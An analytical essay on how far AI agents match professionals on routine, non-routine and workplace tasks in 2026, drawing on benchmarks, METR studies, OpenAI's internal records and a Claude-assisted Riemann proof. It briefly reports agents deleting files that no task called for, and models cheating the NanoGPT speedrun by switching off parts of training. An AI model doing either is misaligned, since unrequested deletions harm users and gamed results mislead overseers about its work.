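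The freelance standard is hard to meet because it applies to a whole project. A client who orders a floor plan and matching 3D images may reject everything because one wall is in the wrong place. Suppose a project has ten parts, all of which must be right, and a model's success on each part is independent of the others. A model that gets 69 percent of the parts right would complete 2.5 percent of projects, and one that gets 91.5 percent right would complete 41 percent. Real projects don't divide so neatly, but the example shows how a moderate improvement on the parts could produce a 16-fold rise in the automation rate. It also shows how a model could do much useful work while completing almost no projects.

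Epoch AI found a similar gap between partial and complete success when it tested models on its own staff's work, which includes graphic design and research planning. The two best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the scoring criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A month later, none of six models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

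Of the four explanations, file types and tools probably account for most of the original gap, and the need to get a whole project right probably accounts for much of the rest. Nobody has tested this directly by grading the same pieces of work under both standards.

### Meeting every requirement, every time

If file types were the only obstacle, models should do well on short tasks that need only a written answer. APEX-Agents, a test by the recruitment company Mercor, has 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, about 88 percent of which require only a message. The professionals who wrote the tasks estimated that each would take one to two hours. Other professionals completed 96 of them in an average of 1.37 hours each, compared with an estimate of 1.70.

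Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) built 33 simulated projects for *APEX-Agents* by having teams of professionals work on each one for five to ten days. The teams left behind an average of 166 files per project, such as emails, spreadsheets and drafts. The agent gets clear instructions about what to produce, but has to find the right information among many irrelevant files. In one task, it has to calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio using the share price from one file and the earnings per share from another.

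Each task has about four criteria, and the agent passes only if it meets them all. In the original results, Google's Gemini 3 Flash passed 24.0 percent of its attempts and GPT-5.2 passed 23.0 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 30 percent by February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham.

These scores probably understate how well models do on ordinary work in the three professions, because the task writers could try their drafts on leading models and make the tasks harder. There is also no pass rate for professionals working under the same conditions, so a score of 30 percent does not show how far the models are behind people. But the low scores suggest that models can struggle with written work too when they have to find the information themselves and get every essential point right.

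Vidgen and colleagues ran every model eight times on each task, which makes it possible to separate ability from consistency:

| Model | Passes a single attempt, on average | Passes at least once in eight | Passes all eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% | 36.7% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.0% | 40.0% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.4% | 34.0% | 8.8% |

Gemini 3 Flash's results on most tasks were all or nothing, like those of METR's models. It never passed about 63 percent of the tasks, always passed 13 percent, and had mixed results on the remaining 23 percent. If it had had a 24 percent chance of passing each task, it would have passed 89 percent of them at least once.

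Rerunning Gemini 3 Flash after a failure can therefore help on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. For a user who needs a task done correctly every week, the last column of the table is the relevant one. Even that column may overstate reliability, because a model that passes eight times can still fail the ninth.

Some mistakes do damage that another attempt cannot repair. Agents deleted files in 36 of the 30,720 runs, or about one in 850, although no task called for it. These deletions are too rare to affect a model's score but serious for someone who has no copy.

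Vidgen and colleagues used an AI model as the judge, and its decisions matched those of human experts on 98.5 percent of the criteria they checked. The Center for AI Safety got much worse results with an AI judge on the freelance projects. The judge passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3 percent. For a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 submitted a realistic picture from an image generator instead of one made from its crude 3D model, and an evaluator had to open the model to notice. An AI judge can check whether an answer contains a particular figure, but it may miss faults that appear only when someone uses the work.

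In *LH-Bench*, Gupta and Chandwani (2026) argue against all-or-nothing scoring for long business tasks, because such work can succeed in some respects and fail in others. For example, the code for a web page may run correctly but break the company's design rules. They score both the result and the agent's process from 1 to 5. These scores show a developer what to fix, but a client still has to decide whether to accept the page.

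Agents' Last Exam (Sun, Han and colleagues, June 2026) applies strict scoring to longer work. More than 250 experts contributed projects they had already finished, many of which had taken days or weeks. Its 1,490 task instances come from 55 fields, and most of the instances are kept private to prevent memorisation. A program compares an agent's work with the expert's reference version or with fixed criteria. For instance, an agent might have to rebuild a computer game so that its maps and characters match the original.

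On the hardest tier of Agents' Last Exam, agents passed less than 1 percent of the tasks on average, though that average includes weak combinations of model and harness. The strongest combination, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, passed under 10 percent of the hardest tier and under half of the easiest. It scored 82 percent on Terminal-Bench, which tests work done through typed commands. Agents' Last Exam also requires agents to use desktop programs with a mouse and keyboard, and agents were weak at this in METR's older comparison of fields too.

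Sun and colleagues chose only tasks with results that could be checked by a program or against clear criteria, so the hardest ones were unmanageable for agents even though their results were checkable. These results predate Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. The June figures are a poor guide to what the newest agents can do, given how much the freelance scores rose between July and November.

### Routine work by standard and by field

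GPT-5.2 took three of these tests around the turn of 2026, so its results show how much the verdict can change for one model:

| What counts as success | Test | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| A grader rates the work at least as good as a professional's | GDPval | 71% |
| At least one of eight attempts meets every requirement | APEX-Agents | 40% |
| A single attempt meets every requirement | APEX-Agents | 23% |
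| All eight attempts meet every requirement | APEX-Agents | 11% |
| A client would accept the whole project | Remote Labor Index | 2.5% |

The freelance score comes from the July leaderboard of Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The tests use different tasks, tools and settings, so the standard of success is not the only cause of the differences in scores. Only the three APEX-Agents rows use the same tasks, and their success rate falls from 40 to 11 percent only because the user needs more consistency.

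None of the tests separates routine tasks from non-routine ones. A designer with a complete brief for a logo still has to decide what would look good. In one GDPval task, a government employee answers a standard question about a savings plan, which leaves much less to decide and is close to routine.

The evidence indicates that the best models typically produce routine reports, letters, spreadsheets and presentations at least as good as those of experienced professionals, provided the brief is complete and someone checks the work. When GDPval launched, models came closest to parity in government, retail and wholesale trade and were much weaker in some other sectors. The overall rate was higher in 2026, but models may still fall short of parity in some occupations.

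In banking, consulting and law, one wrong figure or missed clause can make a well-written answer useless. The APEX-Agents results do not support using early-2026 models for such work without review. They are weaker evidence about simple routine work in these fields, because the task writers aimed for difficult problems.

Creative and technical work is more uneven. AI systems do best on sound, images, written reports and data gathering, according to Welingelichte Kringen's report on Scale AI's findings. They still struggle most with projects whose files must fit together, such as architectural drawings or a 3D model of a house that has to look right from every side. They also often fail at programming projects in the freelance test. A company with a steady supply of similar jobs can learn more from trying an AI system on 20 of those jobs than from the 41.3 percent average.

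In every field, the evidence that AI systems match professionals is weakest on reliability. Newer models may produce fewer catastrophic results than GPT-5 did on GDPval, but a higher win rate does not prove that they do, because a model's typical work can improve without its worst mistakes becoming rarer.

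## Do they match experts on non-routine work that takes a day or more?

In the tests of professional work, a client or task writer had already decided what to ask for. Researchers usually have to choose the question themselves, then judge whether the answer was worth having. METR's update of 20 November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, included both longer tasks and work that calls for the kind of judgement that automating AI research would require.

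### Designing evaluations and scoring arguments

One of METR's judgement tasks, designing new AI evaluations, is non-routine because much of the work is deciding what would make an evaluation good. A designer has to choose an ability worth measuring, find a way to measure it that models can't easily cheat, and avoid duplicating existing tests.

Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if the bar is lower than usefulness, or if the staff did not count a borderline design as useful. Either way, models improved a good deal in a year but did not produce a design that METR's staff clearly wanted to use.

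A result of zero useful designs counts more heavily against a model the more attempts it has made. If a model produces a useful design with probability *p*, the chance that it produces none in *n* attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that succeeds 26 percent of the time has a 5 percent chance of failing ten times in a row. With 30 attempts, a model that succeeds about 10 percent of the time has the same chance of failing every time.

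How to interpret the result also depends on how often human experts succeed. If one in ten designs from outside experts were useful, an expert who submitted ten would have a 35 percent chance of producing nothing useful either. The verdict is therefore better evidence about whether METR can use the models' designs than about whether the models match human experts.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This may be because philosophy has no answer key. Any measure of how well someone scores arguments has to rest on other people's opinions of those arguments, which gives an advantage to a human who learned philosophy in the same tradition. The task's length is unlikely to explain the gap, since a person can normally read and score an argument in much less than a day. The result shows that models do not yet judge arguments as well as people do by METR's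 measure, but it is weaker evidence that philosophers in general would find the models' judgement poor.

Two tasks related to AI research are a narrow basis for conclusions about non-routine work in general. A model that cannot design a useful evaluation might still plan a good advertising campaign. METR chose both tasks, and its own staff scored the evaluation designs. The staff have context that the models lack, and their standards may differ from those of a university laboratory or an AI company.

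The tasks do support the more limited conclusion that models fell short on work that depended mainly on judgement, even though the same update reports that these models can finish some week-long tasks. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that the shortfall did not surprise him. He welcomed the more creative evaluations but thought much more work was needed.

Matt Putz, who contributed to METR's update, expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain hard to establish. Growth in a time horizon can be measured in doublings, but nobody can say how many doublings separate "clearly below the bar" from "borderline above" it.

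### Good engineering, ordinary ideas

A research project can fail because the researcher chose a poor idea or carried out a good one badly. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these failures by recording what agents did throughout 36 long research tasks.

Fifteen of the tasks involve making a computer system perform better, ten are puzzles and challenges, and seven involve developing AI models. The other four involve CUDA, software for programming Nvidia's graphics processors. In each task, the agent starts with a working program that the task's designers deliberately made worse than it could be, and has 2 to 12 hours to improve it. A scoring program rates the result from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the starting version and an expert's solution.

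Seven models attempted every task three times, for a total of 756 runs between June and 10 July 2026. They all used the same harness, Claude Code. Besides the final scores, Li and colleagues calculated three measures from the record of each run:

- Solution framing depends on how high the agent's best score rises and how early.
- Execution is the agent's ability to turn its proposed changes into programs that run correctly.
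- Feedback control is its ability to keep its best version and to recover when a change makes the program worse.

| Model | Average score | Best of three runs | Solution framing | Execution | Feedback control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.739 | 0.790 | 0.612 | 0.967 | 0.920 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.663 | 0.772 | 0.555 | 0.958 | 0.858 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.652 | 0.750 | 0.555 | 0.889 | 0.920 |

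All seven models scored at least 0.88 for execution, while none scored above 0.612 for solution framing. The two scores are not on a common scale, so the gap does not show that the agents were good engineers with poor ideas. The framing measure tracks the agent's best score so far, so it stays low when the task itself is hard. A good idea that takes hours to get working also lowers it.

The review of the solutions is better evidence about whether the agents produce new ideas. Li and colleagues took each model's best solution to each task, 252 in all, and used language models to help judge whether the method was new. Only three were judged new. The strongest solutions mainly adapted or combined established techniques, so Li and colleagues describe the agents as closer to engineering optimisers than to fully autonomous researchers.

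That description is fair, but the study does not measure how far the agents trailed people. An expert with 12 hours to speed up a program would also try known techniques first, and one of them is often the right answer. A rate of three in 252 would be strong evidence against the agents only if experts had found new methods much more often on the same tasks.

The agents' weaknesses also varied with the type of work. On the CUDA tasks, they struggled to find any improvement. When developing AI models, they almost always produced something that ran, with an execution score of 0.985, but they scored only 0.743 for feedback control because they often lost progress they had made.

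In a project that lasts several days, a researcher also has to know which earlier conclusions to trust. The agents usually did better on a task when they had experience from a previous attempt at it, but that experience sometimes led them to accept a mistaken conclusion or stick with a mediocre approach. Experience from other tasks raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's average score by 0.093 and lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 0.017.

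A program scored all of this work, so the agents never had to persuade another researcher that their results were worth having. Kirgis and colleagues came closer to testing this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), where they gave agents research questions whose answers had not yet been published. The agents did the engineering, but the original researchers rejected the results.

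The agents could not have memorised the answers, because they were unpublished. The authors were unusually well qualified to judge, although people who have answered a question in their own way may judge a different answer harshly. The rejected papers, like the evaluation designs at METR, suggest that agents can complete the steps of a research project without producing research that specialists value.

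### How far a research budget goes

METR's expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and people achieve the same improvement, compares them directly on research of this length. In the NanoGPT speedrun, each 1 percent gain in speed took roughly $2,500 of human work. If *A(s)* is the percentage gain that an agent achieves with *s* dollars, its expenditure horizon *s\** is the budget at which

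A(s\*) = s\* / 2,500

METR's highest estimate of the spending at which an agent and a person would make equal gains was $3,300, with each gaining about 1.3 percent. That pays for 22 hours of human work at METR's assumed rate of $150 an hour, so by this estimate the best agent matched skilled people on nearly three working days' worth of non-routine research.

Above that budget, the agent fell behind people. METR allowed each agent to spend at most $10,000. For that amount, people would gain about 4 percent, whereas the best agent gained about 1.5 percent. The limit is a small part of the estimated $250,000 of human work that has gone into the contest.

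According to The Decoder, the contest's maintainer's favourite idea from the agents was a clever low-level improvement by GPT-5.5, but he described most of the others as adjustments to settings. Such adjustments are easy to try, which may be why the agents did well at first and then stalled. Several times, models also cheated with shortcuts, such as switching off parts of the training just before the finish, which gave good results in the test but would have been useless in practice.

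METR's figures are already dated, because they do not cover Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 or anything later. Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, while Opus 4.8, the strongest agent in the speedrun, scored 1.5 percent. If a newer agent could gain 4 percent for $10,000, its expenditure horizon would be equivalent to about 67 hours of human work, three times the highest that METR found.

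The agents worked alone, whereas researchers normally use AI as a tool. METR suggests that a person who knows when to rely on an agent should in theory achieve more than either would alone. It also cites its earlier research, in which people working with AI sometimes did worse than people working without it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The most impressive non-routine result of 2026 came from a person and an AI system working together. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis is that, apart from a known set of "trivial" exceptions, the zeta function equals zero only at points whose real part is 1/2. This function is closely related to how the prime numbers are distributed.

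The work began in earnest on 6 October, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), a Japanese news report. Alpöge and Claude tried several approaches before they found the decisive combination of methods on 15 November. A day later they had also proved a more general version. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) says Alpöge steered the search towards certain approaches while Claude proposed and developed arguments. Claude's part grew over time, and Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

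Alpöge published the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. The proof has more than 17 million lines of code in 175,187 files. Mathematicians examined whether the code stated an easier claim than Riemann's or assumed something that nobody had proved, because a proof with either flaw could still pass the computer's check.

The communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its library of established mathematics, announced the next day that they had certified both the statement and the proof as correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The statement matches the definition of the Riemann hypothesis that Mathlib already contained, according to unwire.hk's Hong Kong news report *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

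Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled every file and found that the five main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. Several independent checking programs also accepted the proof. Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

This is unusually strong verification for a result that nobody has fully understood. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the listing doesn't mean that anyone has found a mistake. The more general result covers a family called Dirichlet L-functions, but not every function to which mathematicians have extended Riemann's hypothesis.

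Understanding the arguments is taking longer than checking them. Alpöge admits that he does not yet follow them all, and some lie outside his speciality. At one line a second, a person would need about 4,800 hours to read the original code. The newsletter thezvi reports that by late November Anthropic had used Claude to shorten it to 76,000 lines, which would take 21 hours to read at the same speed.

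The proof weakens the case that AI systems are limited to ordinary ideas. Claude proposed important ideas for combining existing methods, and the combination solved a problem that generations of mathematicians had failed to solve. Li and colleagues had found that agents mainly combined established techniques, but the proof shows that working this way does not rule out a major discovery.

Whether the proof shows AI matching experts is harder to say. No person had completed the task, so there is no human time to compare with the six weeks that Alpöge and Claude needed. People had also put less effort into the problem than its age suggests. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that many experts spent little time on it because they saw no clear way to begin.

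Claude worked with a professional mathematician, who chose early directions. The account of who contributed what is his own, and a proof checker cannot verify it. He also said that his work with AI had produced more than 250,000 pages, so a person or a program had to find the valuable parts.

A single success does not give a success rate, and an AI company has more reason to announce a solution to a famous problem than to list the problems its model failed to solve. Other announcements followed in late November. The newsletter thezvi reports that Anthropic had proved that VP is not equal to VNP, and that Google was also producing proofs. The VP–VNP problem is, roughly, whether some easily defined algebraic expressions are impossible to calculate efficiently. The newsletter describes no independent or machine checking of these results, so they are much weaker evidence than the Riemann proof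 until other mathematicians confirm them.

### Does feedback explain the differences?

Claude contributed a great deal to proving the Riemann hypothesis but fell short when designing an evaluation that METR would want. Nobody knew beforehand how to do either task, so routineness cannot explain the difference. A more promising explanation is that AI systems do well when they can find out quickly and reliably whether they are right.

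| Work | How an agent can find out it is wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proving the Riemann hypothesis | Lean can check each step | A verified proof, by a mathematician and Claude together |
| Improving programs in the 36 research tasks | A program scores each version | Mostly sound engineering, few new methods |
| Speeding up NanoGPT training | Timed training runs, in which chance can look like a small gain | Level with people up to a budget of $3,300 at best |
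| Designing AI evaluations | METR's researchers judge the design | No design considered useful |
| Scoring philosophical arguments | There is no agreed answer | Worse than people |

Feedback could help in several ways. It lets developers reward a model for correct results during training. It also exposes an agent's mistakes before the agent builds on them, and shows which of several attempts is best.

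The 36-task evaluation shows how much picking the best of several attempts can raise a score. A run of Claude Opus 4.7 cost about $90 and scored 0.739 on average. Three runs of GPT-5.5 cost about $50 in total, and the best of the three scored 0.772 on average. GPT-5.5 scored higher only because a program can identify its best attempt. An attempt picked at random from the three would score 0.663 on average.

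A reliable checker is even more valuable in mathematics, because one correct proof is enough. An agent can submit a thousand wrong proofs without harm if the checker rejects them all. A thousand proposed evaluations would be much less useful to METR, because its staff would have to read them all to find out whether any was good.

But feedback explains only part of these results. Each of the 36 tasks came with a scoring program, and the agents still did much better on some than on others. Their solution-framing score was 0.737 on the puzzles and 0.370 on the CUDA tasks. An agent can learn from a score that its program is slow, but it still has to think of a way to make the program faster.

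Lean can likewise show that a step is valid but not that it helps prove the theorem, so a model could write valid proofs of trivial facts indefinitely. The combination of methods that produced the Riemann proof had to come from Alpöge's direction, Claude's knowledge of mathematics, or a search through many possibilities. Feedback makes such a search more effective but doesn't explain why it succeeded on this problem in six weeks.

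AI systems also do well at some work that can't be checked quickly. On GDPval, graders often preferred AI reports and presentations to those of professionals, although no program could have scored the work reliably. The models had probably learned from many examples of good reports. Far fewer examples exist of good new AI evaluations, so this shortage may explain the poor designs just as well as the lack of feedback does.

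How routine a task is may also affect how well agents do it. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for running finished models. Feedback alone doesn't explain this gap, because programmers can usually test code. Monitoring is probably more routine, because people know most of the signs of trouble in advance.

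The evidence is also uneven, because developers have concentrated on much the same fields as the tests that Naam criticises for selection bias. Mathematics and programming therefore combine fast feedback, plentiful examples and years of attention from AI companies, so comparing them with philosophy cannot show which advantage matters most.

An experiment could better separate the explanations by having the same model design evaluations under two conditions. In one, it would submit each design untested. In the other, it could first run the design on several AI systems, check whether the scores distinguished them, and look for ways to cheat. If experienced judges found many more of the tested designs useful, missing feedback would have been a large part of the problem. If the tested designs ran smoothly but still measured things nobody needed to know, faster feedback of this kind would not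 be enough.

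## Do test results carry over to real workplaces?

Test designers choose and describe their tasks carefully, whereas an employee may ask an agent for something vague or impossible. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google published records of how often their agents succeed at tasks that their own staff give them. Both companies judged their own products, and the records cover AI research and software rather than office work in general. Still, few other large sets of results come from work that people needed done.

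### What OpenAI recorded

OpenAI's first report, from September 2026, drew on sessions between January and July in which its researchers used coding agents. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Nobody set the tasks beforehand, so the sample consists of whatever work these people chose to give the agents.

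OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need, rather than timing people on the same tasks. It used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that reviews and sorts the sessions, to judge whether the work succeeded. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which can change a success rate a good deal. If 40 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, the published rate is 50 percent, but if the unclear ones were failures, the true rate is 40 percent. An AI judge can also be too lenient, as one was on the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index.

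In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The human direction matters because more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention, whereas METR's agents have to finish without help.

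The November report gives success rates for agents working without intervention, which are closer to METR's measure:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI had updated its method by then, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), so these rates do not continue the September series.

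The success rate also depended heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI published three of the rates below in its summary, and the other two come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report.

| Kind of work | Success without intervention |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
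| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for running finished models | 25% |

For broader groups of tasks, TechRadar gives 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for building research infrastructure.

The best and worst kinds of work are 54 percentage points apart, while the two length bands were only 11 points apart in October. Some of the 54-point gap may come from length, if monitoring tasks tend to be short. Even so, a manager at OpenAI who knew only the 46 percent average would underestimate how well agents watch a training run and overestimate how well they write the code that serves a model to customers.

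### Better agents or different requests?

OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise from 23 to 46 percent may not be due only to better agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2 to 4 hours* (2026) notes that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both have contributed.

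A change in what people delegate can also hide progress. Suppose half of a researcher's requests are for monitoring and half are for code to run finished models. At the rates in the table, the agents succeed at 52 percent of them. The researcher then comes to trust the agents and changes the mix to 30 percent monitoring and 70 percent code. The success rate falls to 41 percent, although the agents are as good as before.

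At OpenAI, the agents' work seems to have shifted toward both easier and harder tasks. In January the agents mostly produced research and infrastructure code. By August technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work in the table that agents do best, had grown notably, which would raise the average. But researchers were also handing over more high-level tasks, which would probably lower it.

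A change in the mix of tasks is unlikely to explain the whole rise. The March rate of 23 percent was below the lowest rate in the table, so October's agents should have done slightly better than March's even if every March task had been the kind agents now do worst. This is only a rough check because the rates by kind may cover tasks of other lengths, and requests of the same kind can also get easier. OpenAI could settle this by giving a sample of March's requests to October's agents.

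Anthropic publishes a measure that people sometimes compare with OpenAI's. The company estimates that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The Rundown AI explains that Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, and that the index weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Anthropic's figure is a share of all the work, whereas OpenAI's is a success rate on the work that people chose to delegate. If researchers delegated a tenth of their work and agents succeeded at half of that, OpenAI's measure would be 50 percent, but the agents would have completed only 5 percent of all the work.

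### Naam's case against the benchmarks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses the companies' records to argue that METR's chart and the forecasts based on it badly overstate what agents can do.

He starts from METR's 80% horizon, which he puts at a few seconds for the best model of early 2020 and about 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. For later models, he uses a rule of thumb based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score that Epoch AI calculates from many tests. Among the models METR had measured, the 80% horizon doubled with each gain of about five points on the index.

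Next he estimates the length of real task at which the companies' agents succeed 80 percent of the time. He gets about 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine for Google, which published a similar chart when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model. The estimates from the index are roughly 9 hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times as long, and roughly 6 hours for Google, which is 41 times as long.

Naam finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. This is the most important step in his analysis for forecasts. If the horizon on real tasks doubled every four months, even a 33-fold gap might not matter for long, since it amounts to about five doublings, or 20 months.

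Naam got the 16 minutes by raising OpenAI's reported figure, because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and the agents' tools sometimes fail. He says uncertainty about this adjustment does not much affect his conclusions. He mentions no such adjustment to Google's nine minutes, so the two companies' figures may be closer than they look. Google's chart covers only one period, so it cannot show growth.

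### How much of the gap is real?

The argument doesn't depend on the conversion from the index. Even if no model had improved on Mythos Preview, the benchmark figure would still be 4 hours, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes and 27 times Google's 9 minutes. The conversion roughly doubles the gap at OpenAI.

The rule of thumb is consistent with METR's trend. TechRadar reports that Epoch's index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's version by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At five points per doubling, horizons would double every 4.3 or 3.7 months, respectively. This agreement doesn't independently support the rule, because the rule comes from METR's data. A model could also gain points by improving at subjects that have little to do with long software tasks.

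METR tries to remove faulty tasks from its suite, but requests in a real workplace aren't screened this way. Impossible requests can strongly affect an 80% horizon. If one request in five is impossible, an agent that completes all the others succeeds exactly 80 percent of the time, and any further failure puts it below the threshold.

OpenAI's published rates allow a rough calculation of the effect. Take the middle of each band on a logarithmic scale, 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes, and draw METR's type of curve through the two rates. If a share *u* of the requests is impossible, the success rate on the rest is

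rate on possible tasks = observed rate / (1 − u)

so a rate of 46 percent becomes 57.5 percent when *u* is 20 percent. The curves then give these horizons:

| Share of requests that are impossible | 50% horizon, March | 50% horizon, October | 80% horizon, March | 80% horizon, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 13 min | 16 min |
| 10% | 1 h | 3 h | 15 min | 26 min |
| 20% | 1 h 12 min | 4 h 8 min | 19 min | 44 min |

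The 16 minutes in the first row matches Naam's figure only by coincidence, because he got his after adjusting upward. The 80% horizons are also sensitive to small changes in the data, because they lie far below the two bands that determine the curve. If October's rate for the longer band had been 33 percent instead of 35, the 16 minutes would have been 24.

The October figure of 44 minutes is only about a twelfth of the 9 hours that the index implies. A fifth of requests being impossible can explain part of this gap, but not most of it.

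They matter more for Naam's claim about growth. In the first row, the 80% horizon hardly changes in seven months, which supports his claim. In the last row, it doubles about every six months. The 50% horizon doubles roughly every four to five months in every row, slightly slower than METR's trend. Naam used monthly data from a different period, so these curves do not refute his result, but they suggest that a widening gap at 80% is compatible with fairly fast progress at 50%. OpenAI's agents may have become much better at tasks of several hours while a persistent share of requests failed for reasons that have little to do with length.

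The size of the gap also depends on the success rate used. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd derived it from Anthropic's internal capabilities index. If his estimate refers to 50 percent success, as METR's headline figure does, it is 14 to 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes in the table, or about half of Naam's multiple at 80 percent success.

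### Whose working time?

The largest correction may come from the human completion times. METR's contractors were newcomers, and Naam accepts that a specialist might be up to ten times as fast. He correctly replies that his gaps are much larger than tenfold, but a tenfold correction would shrink them from 33 and 41 times to 3.3 and 4.1 times. Working speed would then account for about two-thirds of the gap at OpenAI, measured in doublings.

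OpenAI describes its estimates only as the time a human would take, so it is unclear whether the correction applies. If OpenAI meant a colleague who knows the code, a task it rates at 16 minutes might take one of METR's contractors more than two hours, and most of the gap disappears. If it meant a competent programmer seeing the code for the first time, its times are already comparable with METR's and the gap is as large as Naam estimated. OpenAI could help to show which reading is right by timing both kinds of people on a few dozen of its tasks.

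The two measures also differ in what counts as success. Unlike METR's staff, a researcher at OpenAI can step in at any time. If she sees the agent searching the wrong folder and tells it the right one, the task doesn't count as a success without intervention, even if the agent would have found the folder a minute later. The workplace figures therefore look worse than METR's for the same ability.

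Test results leave out some failures that matter at work, though. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' code that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified. If an agent passed every test but colleagues rejected half of its work at every task length, it would produce acceptable work only 50% of the time even on the shortest tasks, so it would have no 80% horizon for acceptable work. Correcting the human times does not narrow this gap between passing tests and producing acceptable work.

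The evidence supports a weaker version of Naam's claim. Agents do worse on the work that AI companies give them than a casual reader would infer from METR's horizons, and the gap is probably several-fold on tasks chosen by busy employees. The figures of 33 and 41 depend too much on a high success rate and on undefined human times to be used generally to convert test results into workplace performance.

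### Short horizons and faster research

Some of those Naam criticizes had already conceded part of his argument. He acknowledges that METR understood the difference between its contractors and specialists, and that *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, had warned of a possible gap between benchmark times and real ones. He estimates that the scenario overstated the length of real tasks by more than 100 times, although its forecasts have since been revised. The open-ended tasks in METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, also move in the direction he wants. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review observed that people often misinterpreted the original chart because its measures are complex.

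Others draw the opposite conclusion from the evidence inside AI companies. METR's study of Anthropic found that progress there was running at about twice its earlier pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, published earlier in November in the newsletter thezvi, took this as a sign that AI could soon dramatically speed up its own development.

The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because agents that often fail can still save time if their failures are quick to catch and do little damage. Suppose a researcher gives four agents a three-hour task each, and agents succeed at such tasks 46 percent of the time. On average they complete 1.84 tasks, which would take a person about five and a half hours. If writing each request takes 5 minutes and checking each result takes 20, the researcher spends 1 hour 40 minutes. The saving disappears if checking takes an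 hour and a half per task, or if the researcher misses a bad result that ruins a week of experiments.

OpenAI's staff appear to work in roughly this way. More than two-thirds of its researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) describes a small survey in which 27 of 28 researchers would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024. In a larger survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40 percent of their team's staff to keep the agents for three months.

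Giving up a colleague was only hypothetical, and the respondents work for a company that sells these agents. Still, their answers suggest that a tool can be useful even if it reaches 80 percent reliability only on 16-minute tasks, perhaps because its users have learned which requests are worth trying and can quickly tell when one has gone wrong.

### More code and more finished software

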